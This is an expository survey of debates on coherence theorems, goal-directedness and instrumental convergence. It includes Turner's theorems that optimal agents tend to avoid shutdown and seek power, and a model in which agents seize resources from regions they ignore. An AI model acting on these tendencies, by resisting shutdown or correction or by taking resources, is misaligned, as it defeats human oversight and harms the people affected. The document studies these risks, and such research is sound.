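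Shah described the function slightly differently, giving the agent a score of 1 at each time step if its action was the one the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that this version can fail when the agent adds up its scores and its actions affect how long it survives.

Suppose that, under the policy, a robot drives off a ledge at the second step and is destroyed. Following the policy scores 1 + 1 = 2. If the robot stops at the ledge instead, it scores 0 for that step but can follow the policy for the remaining eight steps of a ten-step run, scoring 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. A robot that maximised its total score would therefore depart from the policy that the function was supposed to explain. The remedy is to give the agent 0 at every step from its first departure onward, so that stopping at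 the ledge scores 1 and driving over it scores 2. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been assuming a process that never ends. In that case either version works, because a departure always loses a point and never makes the run longer.

The corrected construction is sound. Neither side in the later debate disputes the mathematics, but they disagree about whether it matters. One commenter suggested allowing only utility functions on states of the world that contain no record of the agent's actions. The construction then fails, because the utility can't depend on whether the agent followed its policy. Shah replied that he would first want to know why an AI system should have preferences of that kind. He also doubted that restricting utility functions to states would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and included only the features people care about. Otherwise a record like the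 heater log would make the construction work again.

### A twitching robot and an amused customer

To show that such agents need not be aiming at anything, Shah described a robot that only twitches. In the comments, he agreed to think of it as a random number generator connected to motor controls. If the robot twitches left or right at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences. Whichever one occurs, some utility function assigns it 1 and the others 0. The robot has hit a 10-bit target according to that function, yet nobody would call it dangerous.

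A commenter doubted this, because a robot trying to maximise the chance that it twitches in the future might protect itself from breaking down, and might gather resources to do so. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent with that goal would be a threat, but said it would be a different agent from the random robot. If the random robot breaks down at the fourth step, it does nothing to prevent this, and the function that describes it assigns a 1 to the history containing that breakdown.

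Both robots twitch for as long as they function. An observer could tell them apart only by seeing how they respond when something threatens to stop them. The robot that wants to twitch values a feature that many histories share, and it can get more of that feature by changing the world. The random robot has a utility function only because someone wrote one down after watching it. The theorem covers both robots, but the argument that advanced agents are dangerous requires an agent like the one that wants to twitch.

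Shah argues that an agent could in principle understand the world very well, including how to change it, and never use that knowledge when it acts. This is his answer to the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent, so the example doesn't apply to advanced AI. If "intelligent" excludes such an agent by definition, the open question becomes whether people should build intelligent agents or something else that is just as useful. Shah agrees that no one would build a knowledgeable robot that only twitches, but that is a fact about what people choose to build. In his post, he argues only against the claim that an agent must have goals because it is intelligent, which people often confuse with the claim that people are particularly likely to build agents with goals.

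He also expects an agent to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time if it contains an explicit utility function and computes which action maximises it. Such a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, whereas his construction usually produces functions that nobody would write.

Steven Byrnes gives a more ordinary example in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A restaurant customer keeps changing his pizza order until he is back where he began, because he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. If each trip is worth two cents to him and a round of three trips costs him one cent, he gains five cents by his own standards. To an observer, he looks exactly like the customer with cyclic preferences, but nobody is exploiting him.

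The restaurant could tell the two customers apart by letting people change their order with a button instead of through the waiter. The amused customer would lose interest, while the one with cyclic preferences would go on paying. So the two kinds of preference lead to different predictions, but only once someone has a hypothesis about what the customer values and tests it in a new situation.

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that a waiter running around is also a future state, since it comes after the customer speaks. But Byrnes's test depends on the state of the world after the course of action is over, and by then the waiter has stopped running.

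Even preferences about states can explain the circle of swaps if they change with time. A commenter on Shah's post imagined an agent whose favorite changes from one moment to the next, in a repeating cycle of three. If a pizza customer's tastes changed like this, each swap would bring her the slice she likes best at that moment. The commenter thought that ruling out such rapidly changing tastes might make the argument work, and intuitively expected AI systems to have utility functions over states. Shah objected only to people presenting this intuition as a mathematical result.

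### What the theorem adds in a predictable world

Shah considers what the theorem is for if every policy maximises some utility function, starting with an agent that can perfectly predict a world without chance. This agent never has to choose between mixtures of outcomes, so the continuity and independence axioms, which concern such mixtures, don't constrain its choices. The main remaining requirement is that its preferences be transitive, meaning that if it chooses A over B and B over C, it must also choose A over C.

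But the danger from advanced AI shouldn't depend on whether the world involves chance. An agent that could foresee everything would be, if anything, more dangerous. So if the argument for danger relied on the theorem alone, then in a predictable world it would have to derive the danger from transitivity alone. Shah thought this was obviously impossible and concluded that the argument must depend on another premise.

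He sees the theorem as a compact way to describe choices. With 1,000 outcomes, a full list of choices would cover 499,500 pairs. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes can replace that list. Adding lotteries makes the options infinite, so no list could cover them, but if the four axioms hold, 1,000 numbers are enough, one for each outcome. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are, so a condition such as "more money is always better" has to come from outside it.

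Shah thinks the danger depends much more on which outcomes an AI system ranks highly than on how it weighs one lottery against another. Despite a common worry, a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function need not cause a catastrophe. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a small error might be to give 1 to a history in which the only harm is that someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worry makes sense when the error concerns some broad feature of the world, for example when the function rewards pleasant experiences and ignores whether they reflect reality. An agent could then improve its score enormously by changing things that people care about. Such functions are a special class, and the axioms don't favour them.

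Coherence arguments can still be useful for studying a particular system. One of Shah's critics gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that it benefits from food and that its route doesn't matter in itself, then wasted energy is a real loss, and we can check how well the bacterium avoids it. Shah accepted this. It is often easy to see what counts as a resource for a given system, and with that assumption the theorems have content. He objected to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent.

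### How finely to divide outcomes

Philosophers had met the same difficulty decades earlier, in a debate about whether people ever really have cyclic preferences. In John Broome's example from the early 1990s, a man named Maurice chooses a trip to Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

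Maurice's preferences look cyclic. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. But he can deny that this is a cycle by treating staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains as different outcomes, since only the second is cowardly. With four outcomes instead of three, the cycle disappears. Philosophers call this fine individuation of outcomes. In terms of trajectories, Maurice's preferences depend on how he came to be at home as well as on where he is.

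James Dreier, a philosopher who works on practical rationality, saw that the move threatens to make the axioms trivial. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. Because the choices were made at different times and between different alternatives, one can always claim that the Y in the first choice wasn't the same outcome as the Y in the second. No behaviour could then reveal a violation of transitivity. Shah found Dreier's work after writing his post and saw that it contained nearly all of his own technical argument. In what he warned was a rough summary, Shah described Dreier's solution as asking people whether they had been dividing outcomes in this way and, if they hadn't, concluding that their preferences were inconsistent.

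The same argument can be made about someone who gives away money for nothing. One reviewer of Shah's post considered it a coherence argument that no sensible person would agree to give away unlimited money for nothing, and thought that this does imply some degree of goal-direction. Shah replied that a person could do so consistently, either because the recipient would make better use of the money or because the giver cares about the recipient's happiness.

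Broome's answer was that two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to care how one came to be at home, Maurice is choosing among four outcomes and his preferences are not cyclic. But a slice of mushroom pizza tastes the same whether it arrived first or after two swaps. If a customer has no reason to prefer one to the other, rationality requires her to be indifferent between them, so they count as a single outcome and her preferences are cyclic. The same principle would exclude the function that makes the twitching robot a perfect maximiser, since there is no good reason to prefer one random sequence of twitches to another.

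This gives the axioms some content again, but someone now has to judge which preferences are reasonable, and consistency alone can't settle that. Broome used this conclusion to argue against the view that reason requires only that people's preferences be consistent.

Broome's principle has two drawbacks for the dispute about AI. First, it is a standard for rational preferences, and an artificial agent might be very capable without meeting it. Second, it allows many preferences about how things happen. Most people would think it reasonable to care whether someone asked first, kept a promise or told the truth, even if the final result is the same. So an agent could satisfy both the axioms and Broome's principle and still care about things other than future states.

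### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post and agreed that the theorem doesn't show that agents will be goal-directed. But she thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who in her reading was arguing that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. The reasons to expect goal-directed agents are separate from that argument.

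Kosoy's own answer is that if some AI systems are dangerous, people will need AI to protect them. That protection may involve sophisticated long-term plans for changing the physical world, perhaps drastically, and she thinks the ability to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. She therefore sees goal-directed agents as both the main source of the danger and the most straightforward way to deal with it.

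Shah agreed that people will want AI systems that find actions with good long-term consequences, but he questioned whether a system that can plan must be a goal-directed agent. Google Maps plans routes, but it doesn't try to acquire resources or stop anyone from closing the app.

Kosoy rejected the comparison because Google Maps works entirely within a map that someone gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world from very little. A system with any sufficiently sophisticated model would find out that resources and survival help with its plans. She also didn't think it would help much to have a person carry out the plan. A person who blindly follows a plan they don't understand is merely an extension of the machine, and a person who understands the plan could just as well check it and let the machine carry it out.

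This reply is strongest for large, long-running tasks, where the plan is likely to require resources and protection from interference. It gives weaker support to the claim that an agent cares only about future states. Kosoy's point about general intelligence establishes that a planner would see the advantage of disabling its off switch, but the planner could still leave the switch alone if it gave enough weight to doing so.

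Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, and he described his post as a constraint on which arguments for that conclusion are valid. He did not claim that AI would be safe. Yudkowsky's 2026 answer to him relied on how training shapes agents, not on the theorem alone. Kosoy conceded that knowing goal-directed agents maximise expected utility "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints on the utility function. She concluded that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are the wrong starting point for a theory of goal-directed behaviour, and that researchers should look for better assumptions.

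## Replies from simplicity and from pressure towards consistency, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, several people accepted Shah's point that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but argued that it matters less than it seems. Some replied that most of these functions are far too long to be worth considering. Others wanted to limit which histories count as different outcomes, and still others argued that the pressures that make agents more consistent also tend to make them more goal-directed.

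### The shorter of two programs

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez agreed that the twitching robot maximises a utility function, but asked whether anyone gains by describing it that way. He imagined having to send someone a Python program that predicts the robot. One program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the best one according to the robot's utility function. The second program is longer and no more accurate. If the twitches follow a complicated pattern, the first program has to be longer, but Fernandez expects it to remain shorter than the second, because it can use regularities in the robot's machinery.

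One could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is usually easier to ask what one would do in its position to win. Fernandez therefore proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as maximising expected utility. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. In his version for human observers, a system seems goal-directed to someone if that person can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser.

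This is close to Yudkowsky's test based on message length, but Fernandez also uses it to argue that systems fitting his definition are likely to be dangerous, since he expects most of them to seek survival and computing power. His example is the robot's own strange utility function, rewritten as an extremely detailed description of one world, with no mention of twitching. An agent trying to bring about exactly that world would need a good model of its surroundings and a lot of computing power, and would have to avoid being switched off too early. The real robot needs none of this, so the danger comes from having to search for a way to reach a target.

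Shah replied that this proves too much. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had goals, and that may be the best model these people have, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. His objection works against the version for human observers but has less force against the version based on the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what an observer knows. Another reply in the discussion was that the definition should cover mice without implying that mice are dangerous, and that the danger grows with the optimisation power of the best model. Shah also saw Fernandez's post as compatible with his own, since it bases the argument for danger on goal-directedness and not on utility maximisation alone.

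One commenter doubted that the definition would help anyone assess a proposed AI design. Applying it would require working out how the system behaves and comparing that with what various maximisers would do. By then, one could probably tell directly whether the system would deceive people. Fernandez also left a large gap in the argument by deferring to another post his reasons for thinking that maximisation will be the best model of most systems more intelligent than the observer.

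### Policies too large to store

The commenter who had corrected Shah's construction made a similar point about physical limits. An arbitrary policy over histories may need a separate instruction for each history. If an agent receives one of two observations at each step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible observation histories after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build a lookup table with an entry for each history. Any real agent has to treat many histories alike, and the commenter thought this brought it closer to caring about states.

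Shah answered that one could still build the randomly twitching robot. The commenter borrowed Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be harder to build than one without the exception. Shah accepted that an AI system's beliefs would probably be consistent where people's are, but thought that showing this was quite different from showing that the system has a goal. The commenter suspected that they really disagreed about how far an agent can depart from goal-directed behaviour before its performance suffers.

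Simplicity rules out arbitrary lists of states as well as arbitrary lists of histories. Specifying an arbitrary division of the heated room's 1,024 ten-step histories into good and bad ones takes 1,024 bits, one for each history, whereas the short sentence "don't run the heater in the first step" picks out 512 of them. An arbitrary division of 1,024 final states would also take 1,024 bits, and "20 degrees at midnight" is also short. So a preference for short descriptions gives no reason to expect an agent to care about the temperature and not about when the heater ran.

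"Always tell the truth" is another simple rule about actions. An agent needs a concept of truth to follow it, but "make people happy" also requires difficult concepts. By Fernandez's definition, the truthful agent might not be goal-directed, since we may predict its statements better by assuming that it says what it believes than by modelling it as a maximiser. Yet its behaviour isn't random, and it could be very capable. But "make as many true statements as possible over the next century" is almost as short, and an agent with that goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. We therefore can't tell from the length of the description which of the two an agent will have.

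### Histories that nobody would tell apart

A 2019 post on coherent behaviour described a dilemma about how to define outcomes. If outcomes are states, the theory excludes some ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single year's state has to contain a record of all the earlier readers. If outcomes are whole trajectories, the theory allows these goals, but then Shah's construction applies.

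One commenter proposed a position in between, which treats two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Such a process could be a developer improving a product, or natural selection. The commenter understood Yudkowsky to be saying that these processes detect and remove behaviour that counts as a clear loss by their criteria, so outcomes should be defined by the differences these processes might respond to.

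This blocks Shah's construction. Nobody is likely to care whether the robot twitches left-right-left or left-left-right, so both sequences belong to the same group and must get the same utility. No function can then give 1 to the actual sequence and 0 to the others. The robot can still maximise a function that gives every group the same score, because an agent that is indifferent to everything never makes a mistake. Another commenter noted that exact ties almost never occur in a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution. That is a reason to ignore complete indifference, but the grouping still requires ties within each group.

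Whether the grouping leaves only preferences about states depends on who is distinguishing between histories. If the only relevant optimiser is a developer who reads the thermometer at the end, the eight histories of the three-step room fall into three groups, one for each final temperature. Agent B's utility function is then not allowed, because it gives different values to two histories that both end at 20 degrees: 7 to heating three times (HHH) and 10 to waiting once and heating twice (WHH).

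Now add a tenant who cares whether the heater ran in the first step. There are five groups:

| Final temperature | Heater on in first step | Histories | Utility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | HHH, HHW, HWH | 7 |
| 20 | no | WHH | 10 |
| 19 | yes | HWW | 2 |
| 19 | no | WHW, WWH | 5 |
| 18 | no | WWW | 0 |

Utility B now gives the same score to every history in a group, so it is allowed again. Since people care whether someone asked first or told the truth, a realistic grouping would keep many preferences about how things happen.

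The commenter wasn't sure what larger conclusion the repaired argument was meant to support. The post's author replied that if the argument relies on empirical facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments add little to it. Another participant thought the right set of outcomes would be larger than the set of states but much smaller than the set of trajectories, and that the theorem would probably still have worrying implications for it. The author answered that nobody had yet made that argument.

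### Grace's argument from pressure

Grace raised a different objection, that Shah had asked what coherence logically rules out, when what it makes likely matters more for predicting AI systems. A consideration that rules out no behaviour can still make some behaviours much more common than others.

She also argued that an observer who can invent a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour hasn't shown that the agent is consistent, because consistency depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. In her example, a creature called Alex twitches on the ground. If Alex wants that exact series of twitches, there is nothing to correct. But if its preferences conflict, and it can notice this and change them, it has a reason to do so. Once it does, it will behave differently, even though an observer could have explained the earlier twitching as perfectly consistent.

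Grace compares two parked cars to show that internal preferences can be real and separate from behaviour. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

In another example, a shopping assistant called Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. Assistant-Bot might simply enjoy agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it is giving away money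 it would rather the user kept.

Pressure towards consistency could come from three places. The agent might reform its own preferences. Its designers, or a selection process that favours success, might make it more consistent. Or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace mostly discusses the first and expects the other two to be similar.

She then argues from consistency to goal-directed behaviour. She expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self, with less internal conflict. If an agent is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less, because an agent in conflict is like two drivers who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel, getting less far in any direction than either would alone. So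 reform should usually make an agent push harder towards something it already wanted, and rarely make it want one exact sequence of twitches.

Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is. People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, and it can change its own preferences. It also has to regard the loss as a reason to change. An agent that has paid for a series of trades that left it where it started might instead decide that losing money is good, since it approved of every trade.

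A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a simple patch can also relieve the pressure towards consistency. The pizza customer could learn to refuse that one seller's third offer and otherwise keep her cyclic preferences.

Pressure from designers depends on how they build the system. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. He made an exception for a system that gets its power from running known algorithms on a lot of hardware and can't modify itself or create other agents. Shah found the distinction unclear because known algorithms are often highly optimised already.

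### What Shah and Ngo replied

Shah said that Grace had misunderstood the question his post addressed, which was whether intelligence alone implies caring about anything. He thought her argument worked if an agent cares about things and those things are probably simple, but that it then assumes goal-directedness from the start. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program built from specialist knowledge, wouldn't care about anything, and thought it questionable at best whether OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

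Grace then separated having goals weakly from having them strongly. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument concerned the step from weak goals to strong ones, whereas Shah doubted the step from intelligence to weak goals. They mostly agreed. The pressure towards consistency probably doesn't act on a system with no goals, and neither knew how strong it is in other systems. Rob Bensinger suggested that the title of Shah's post had caused some of the confusion, since in ordinary speech "imply" often means "make likely".

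Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. He didn't think anyone knew what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser, except as a description of its behaviour. He compared utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its health points run out, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points.

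Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a number would be extremely useful if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide for someone designing an artificial liver, who has to understand cells and metabolism. He thought AI designers similarly need to understand concepts, instincts and desires. Adam Shimi, who was also studying goal-directedness, hoped that restricting utility functions with assumptions about how minds work would capture most of what matters. Ngo doubted this because early AI research had tried to translate concepts into formal mathematics and had largely failed.

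This objection weakens the claim about a hidden utility function more than it weakens the example of the two cars. An agent can lose something because its drives conflict, even if no number inside it represents utility.

### Whether the consistent part wins

The 2023 discussion *Is strong coherence anti natural* contains a stronger version of the argument. One participant imagines a mind made of many parts, some of which work together towards a result while the rest get in one another's way. The cooperating parts achieve more, so a small consistent core can win over the rest. A mind that was only partly goal-directed would then become goal-directed throughout.

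The reply was that the argument overlooks that values may depend on context. A person may be competitive at chess and generous with friends without any conflict between the two. The core of an agent's values prevails over the other parts only if they obstruct it and it has some means of changing them. A rule to ask before heating does obstruct a goal of warming the room as soon as possible, so the argument has some force here, but it doesn't explain why the goal should prevail over the rule.

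An agent that is inconsistent about asking shows what ordinary reform would do. In the two-step version of the room, agent B waits because it deducts 6 points for heating before the tenant can object. Suppose it deducts 6 on some evenings and only 3 on others, for no reason. It then waits on the first kind of evening and heats at once on the second, when heating at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 5. By Grace's reasoning about the red balls, it should settle on a deduction between 3 and 6. It would then be consistent and still care about how the room gets warm.

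Grace accepts something similar in her example of a creature that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are odd but don't conflict, so it has no internal reason to change them, though its makers might. If they refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and their AI system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, they will want to correct it. In the same way, an owner who wants only a warm room has a reason to remove the deduction, while a tenant who wants time to object has a reason to keep it.

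Pressure towards consistency therefore supports the claim that agents will become consistent. It supports the claim that they will steer the future into a small set of states only if they already care mainly about outcomes, because it makes such agents better at reaching the outcomes they prefer. Simplicity makes arbitrary preferences unlikely, but does not favour preferences about states over preferences about actions. Of these replies, only grouping trajectories could restrict an agent to preferences about future states, and only if the processes that shape the agent respond solely to results.

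## How the case for power-seeking depends on what utility is defined over, 2008 to 2024

Consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants, but if the instrumental convergence thesis is right, people can predict some of the agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. From 2015 onwards, several researchers turned the thesis into theorems, which make it easier to see how much it depends on what the agent's utility function is defined over.

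### The verbal argument

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Suppose a system always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips without it, it has a reason to prevent its own destruction, even though it places no value on existing. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, and to collect materials and computing power.

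Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form: many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means, because those means would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He disliked the word "drive" because people don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them helps with many other goals.

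The second half of this thesis doesn't follow automatically from the first. Extra money would help with almost any hobby, but most people with hobbies don't take a second job. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning also requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future, and so has preferences over future states. An agent that cares only about answering the present question truthfully gains nothing by still existing next year. He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals. If other agents won't make deals with it because they can't trust it, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify this. It would then have a preference about how things happen, acquired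 because that preference gets better results.

### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Some critics of Omohundro thought that a powerful AI system might leave people alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere, or might prefer to trade with them. To examine such claims, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources and some produce them, and the agent can move resources between regions. Regions affect one another only in this way. The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

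U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i. The value of a history is the value of its final state, so this model assumes preferences over states from the start.

The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region adds the same amount to total utility. Suppose it can gain resources there without any permanent loss, as when solar panels return the energy used to make them. Let u be the highest total it can achieve in the other regions without those resources. If the resources would allow it to exceed u, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region it is indifferent to. This is because a strategy that leaves the region alone achieves at most u elsewhere, and the region contributes the same amount either way, so the agent can achieve a higher total by taking the resources.

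Their example is a "Bit Universe" in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions, each containing four 0s, and the agent cares about the first but not the other. If it stays out of the second region, it has to burn two bits in the first to change the remaining two to 1s. If it burns all four bits in the second region instead, it has enough energy to change all four in the first.

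The agent may still take the second region's resources if it cares somewhat about that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it does so whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. If it cares a lot about the region, it interferes to change the 0s there to 1s, whether or not anyone living there likes 1s.

The result changes if the agent also cares how it gets its resources. Suppose it loses 3 points for entering the second region without permission. Burning that region then scores 4 − 3 = 1, which is worse than the 2 points for staying out. With a deduction of only 1 point, it would go in, since 4 − 1 = 3. If each region had 100 bits instead of four, going in would gain it 50 points, so a deduction of 3 would not keep it out. A preference about the path protects the region only if the preference outweighs what the agent could gain by going in, and a very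 capable agent could gain a great deal.

The model is a partial answer to the critics. Energy elsewhere isn't a reason to leave Earth alone, because the agent can take both. The agent would leave Earth's resources only if taking them used more resources than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible given that each square metre of land gets around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. The agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force. But the model assumes a perfect maximiser that stands outside the world it acts on, so it can represent the agent's own destruction only awkwardly, for example by a rule that the agent's actions stop having any effect.

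### What "most reward functions" means

The region theorem applies to one utility function at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what optimal behaviour has in common across many reward functions. They used Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the state, so an action matters only because of the states it leads to.

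They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

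Determining whether optimal agents tend to choose the more powerful states requires a definition of "tend". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later illustrated the term with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and gets a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is best in two of them, and one of the fruits is best in the other four.

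The six assignments form an orbit, the set of all rearrangements of one reward function. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour staying alive as favour dying. Their proof relies on a symmetry. If a reward function makes death the best ending, swapping its rewards for death and the cherry produces a function that makes staying alive best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so the functions that favour death can't outnumber those that favour survival.

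They apply this to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends not to stay in any given state forever, because there are usually others it could stay in. Shutdown is a state it can never leave, so it tends to avoid shutdown. They conclude that agents of this kind, if physically able, would generally stop people from deactivating them.

The result doesn't cover every way of gaining power. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. This person could increase their power slightly by spending a moment upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place, but for most destinations it is better to go there straight away. The theorems also require an optimal agent in a finite world that it can fully observe, and they do not establish when an agent that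 gains power takes it from others.

### One way to be off, four ways to stay on

Turner later extended these theorems to utility functions on histories and found that the conclusion depends on what the history contains. A small machine with a lamp shows why. At the first step, the machine either presses its own off switch or leaves it alone. At each of the next two steps, it chooses red or green, even if it is off. The lamp lights up in the chosen colour if the machine is on and stays dark otherwise.

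If each possible outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every outcome is equally likely to be the best one. The chance that the machine stays on is therefore the share of outcomes in which it is on.

| What the utility function scores | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last colour of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
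| All the colours the lamp shows | 1 | 4 | 4 in 5 |
| The colours and the machine's own actions | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |

In the second row, being on gives four outcomes (red–red, red–green, green–red and green–green), while being off gives only dark–dark. In the third row, pressing the switch and then choosing red twice counts as a different outcome from pressing it and then choosing green twice, although the lamp looks the same in both cases. On and off now have four outcomes each, so random utilities favour neither. With ten further choices instead of two, the chances would be 2 in 3 for the first row, 1,024 in 1,025 for the second, and still 1 in 2 for the third.

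An agent that cares about the whole sequence of its observations therefore has a stronger tendency to stay on than one that cares only about the last. Both of the lower rows describe preferences over trajectories, but the tendency disappears only when utility also depends on the agent's own actions. Turner thought the best behaviour for a random utility function of that kind would look like random twitching, as in Shah's robot example. He suggested that preferences about observations or states of the world give an agent its reason to seek power.

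The even split in the bottom row is an average. Some utility functions on actions and observations ignore the actions, and an agent with one of these tends to stay on just as in the second row. A random draw almost never produces such a function, but a person who wants a warm room or a working factory may well write one. Letting utility depend on the agent's actions therefore doesn't make the agent safe.

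As with the heater log, a record of the agent's actions can restore the even split when the utility function scores only observations or states. Turner noted that showing the agent its previous action at each step lets one turn any function on actions and observations into one on observations. If the lamp machine printed its choices on a strip of paper even while off, each side would again have four outcomes.

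The bottom row also depends on a convention. The standard model has the agent pick an action at every step, even when its actions have no effect, so the row counts red and green choices by a machine that is off. A real machine without power doesn't choose anything. If we count only the choices it makes while running, there is one history after shutdown and four after staying on, so the chance is 4 in 5 even when actions matter. Turner's result is correct for his model, but it doesn't establish that agents with random preferences about their own actions would be indifferent to a real off switch.

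### Decision procedures that one can redirect

All these agents choose the best available option, which real systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument doesn't require this. They consider any decision procedure whose settings, such as a reward function or a list of numbers, can be adjusted. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n such rearrangements have results that never overlap, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

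The theorem can apply even if the procedure isn't sensible. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1, so five of its six settings lead to B. Another ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because that procedure isn't retargetable. Counting the rearrangements also gives stronger results for optimal agents. For a small environment from the earlier work, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises the lower bound on the share of each orbit that favours avoiding shutdown from one-half to three-quarters.

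They applied the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts on a platform with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. An agent with random rewards for its first action chooses one of the other four actions four times in five, so it usually dies. An agent with random rewards for what it will see a thousand steps later usually climbs down, because almost everything it could see by then requires it to be alive. The two agents face the same danger but behave differently because one has preferences about its first action and the other has preferences about what comes later.

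Turner and Tadepalli say their results are less worrying when a system is retargetable over actions instead of final outcomes. But they think such systems would be less useful in practice, because people want to tell an AI system what to achieve and let it work out the steps.

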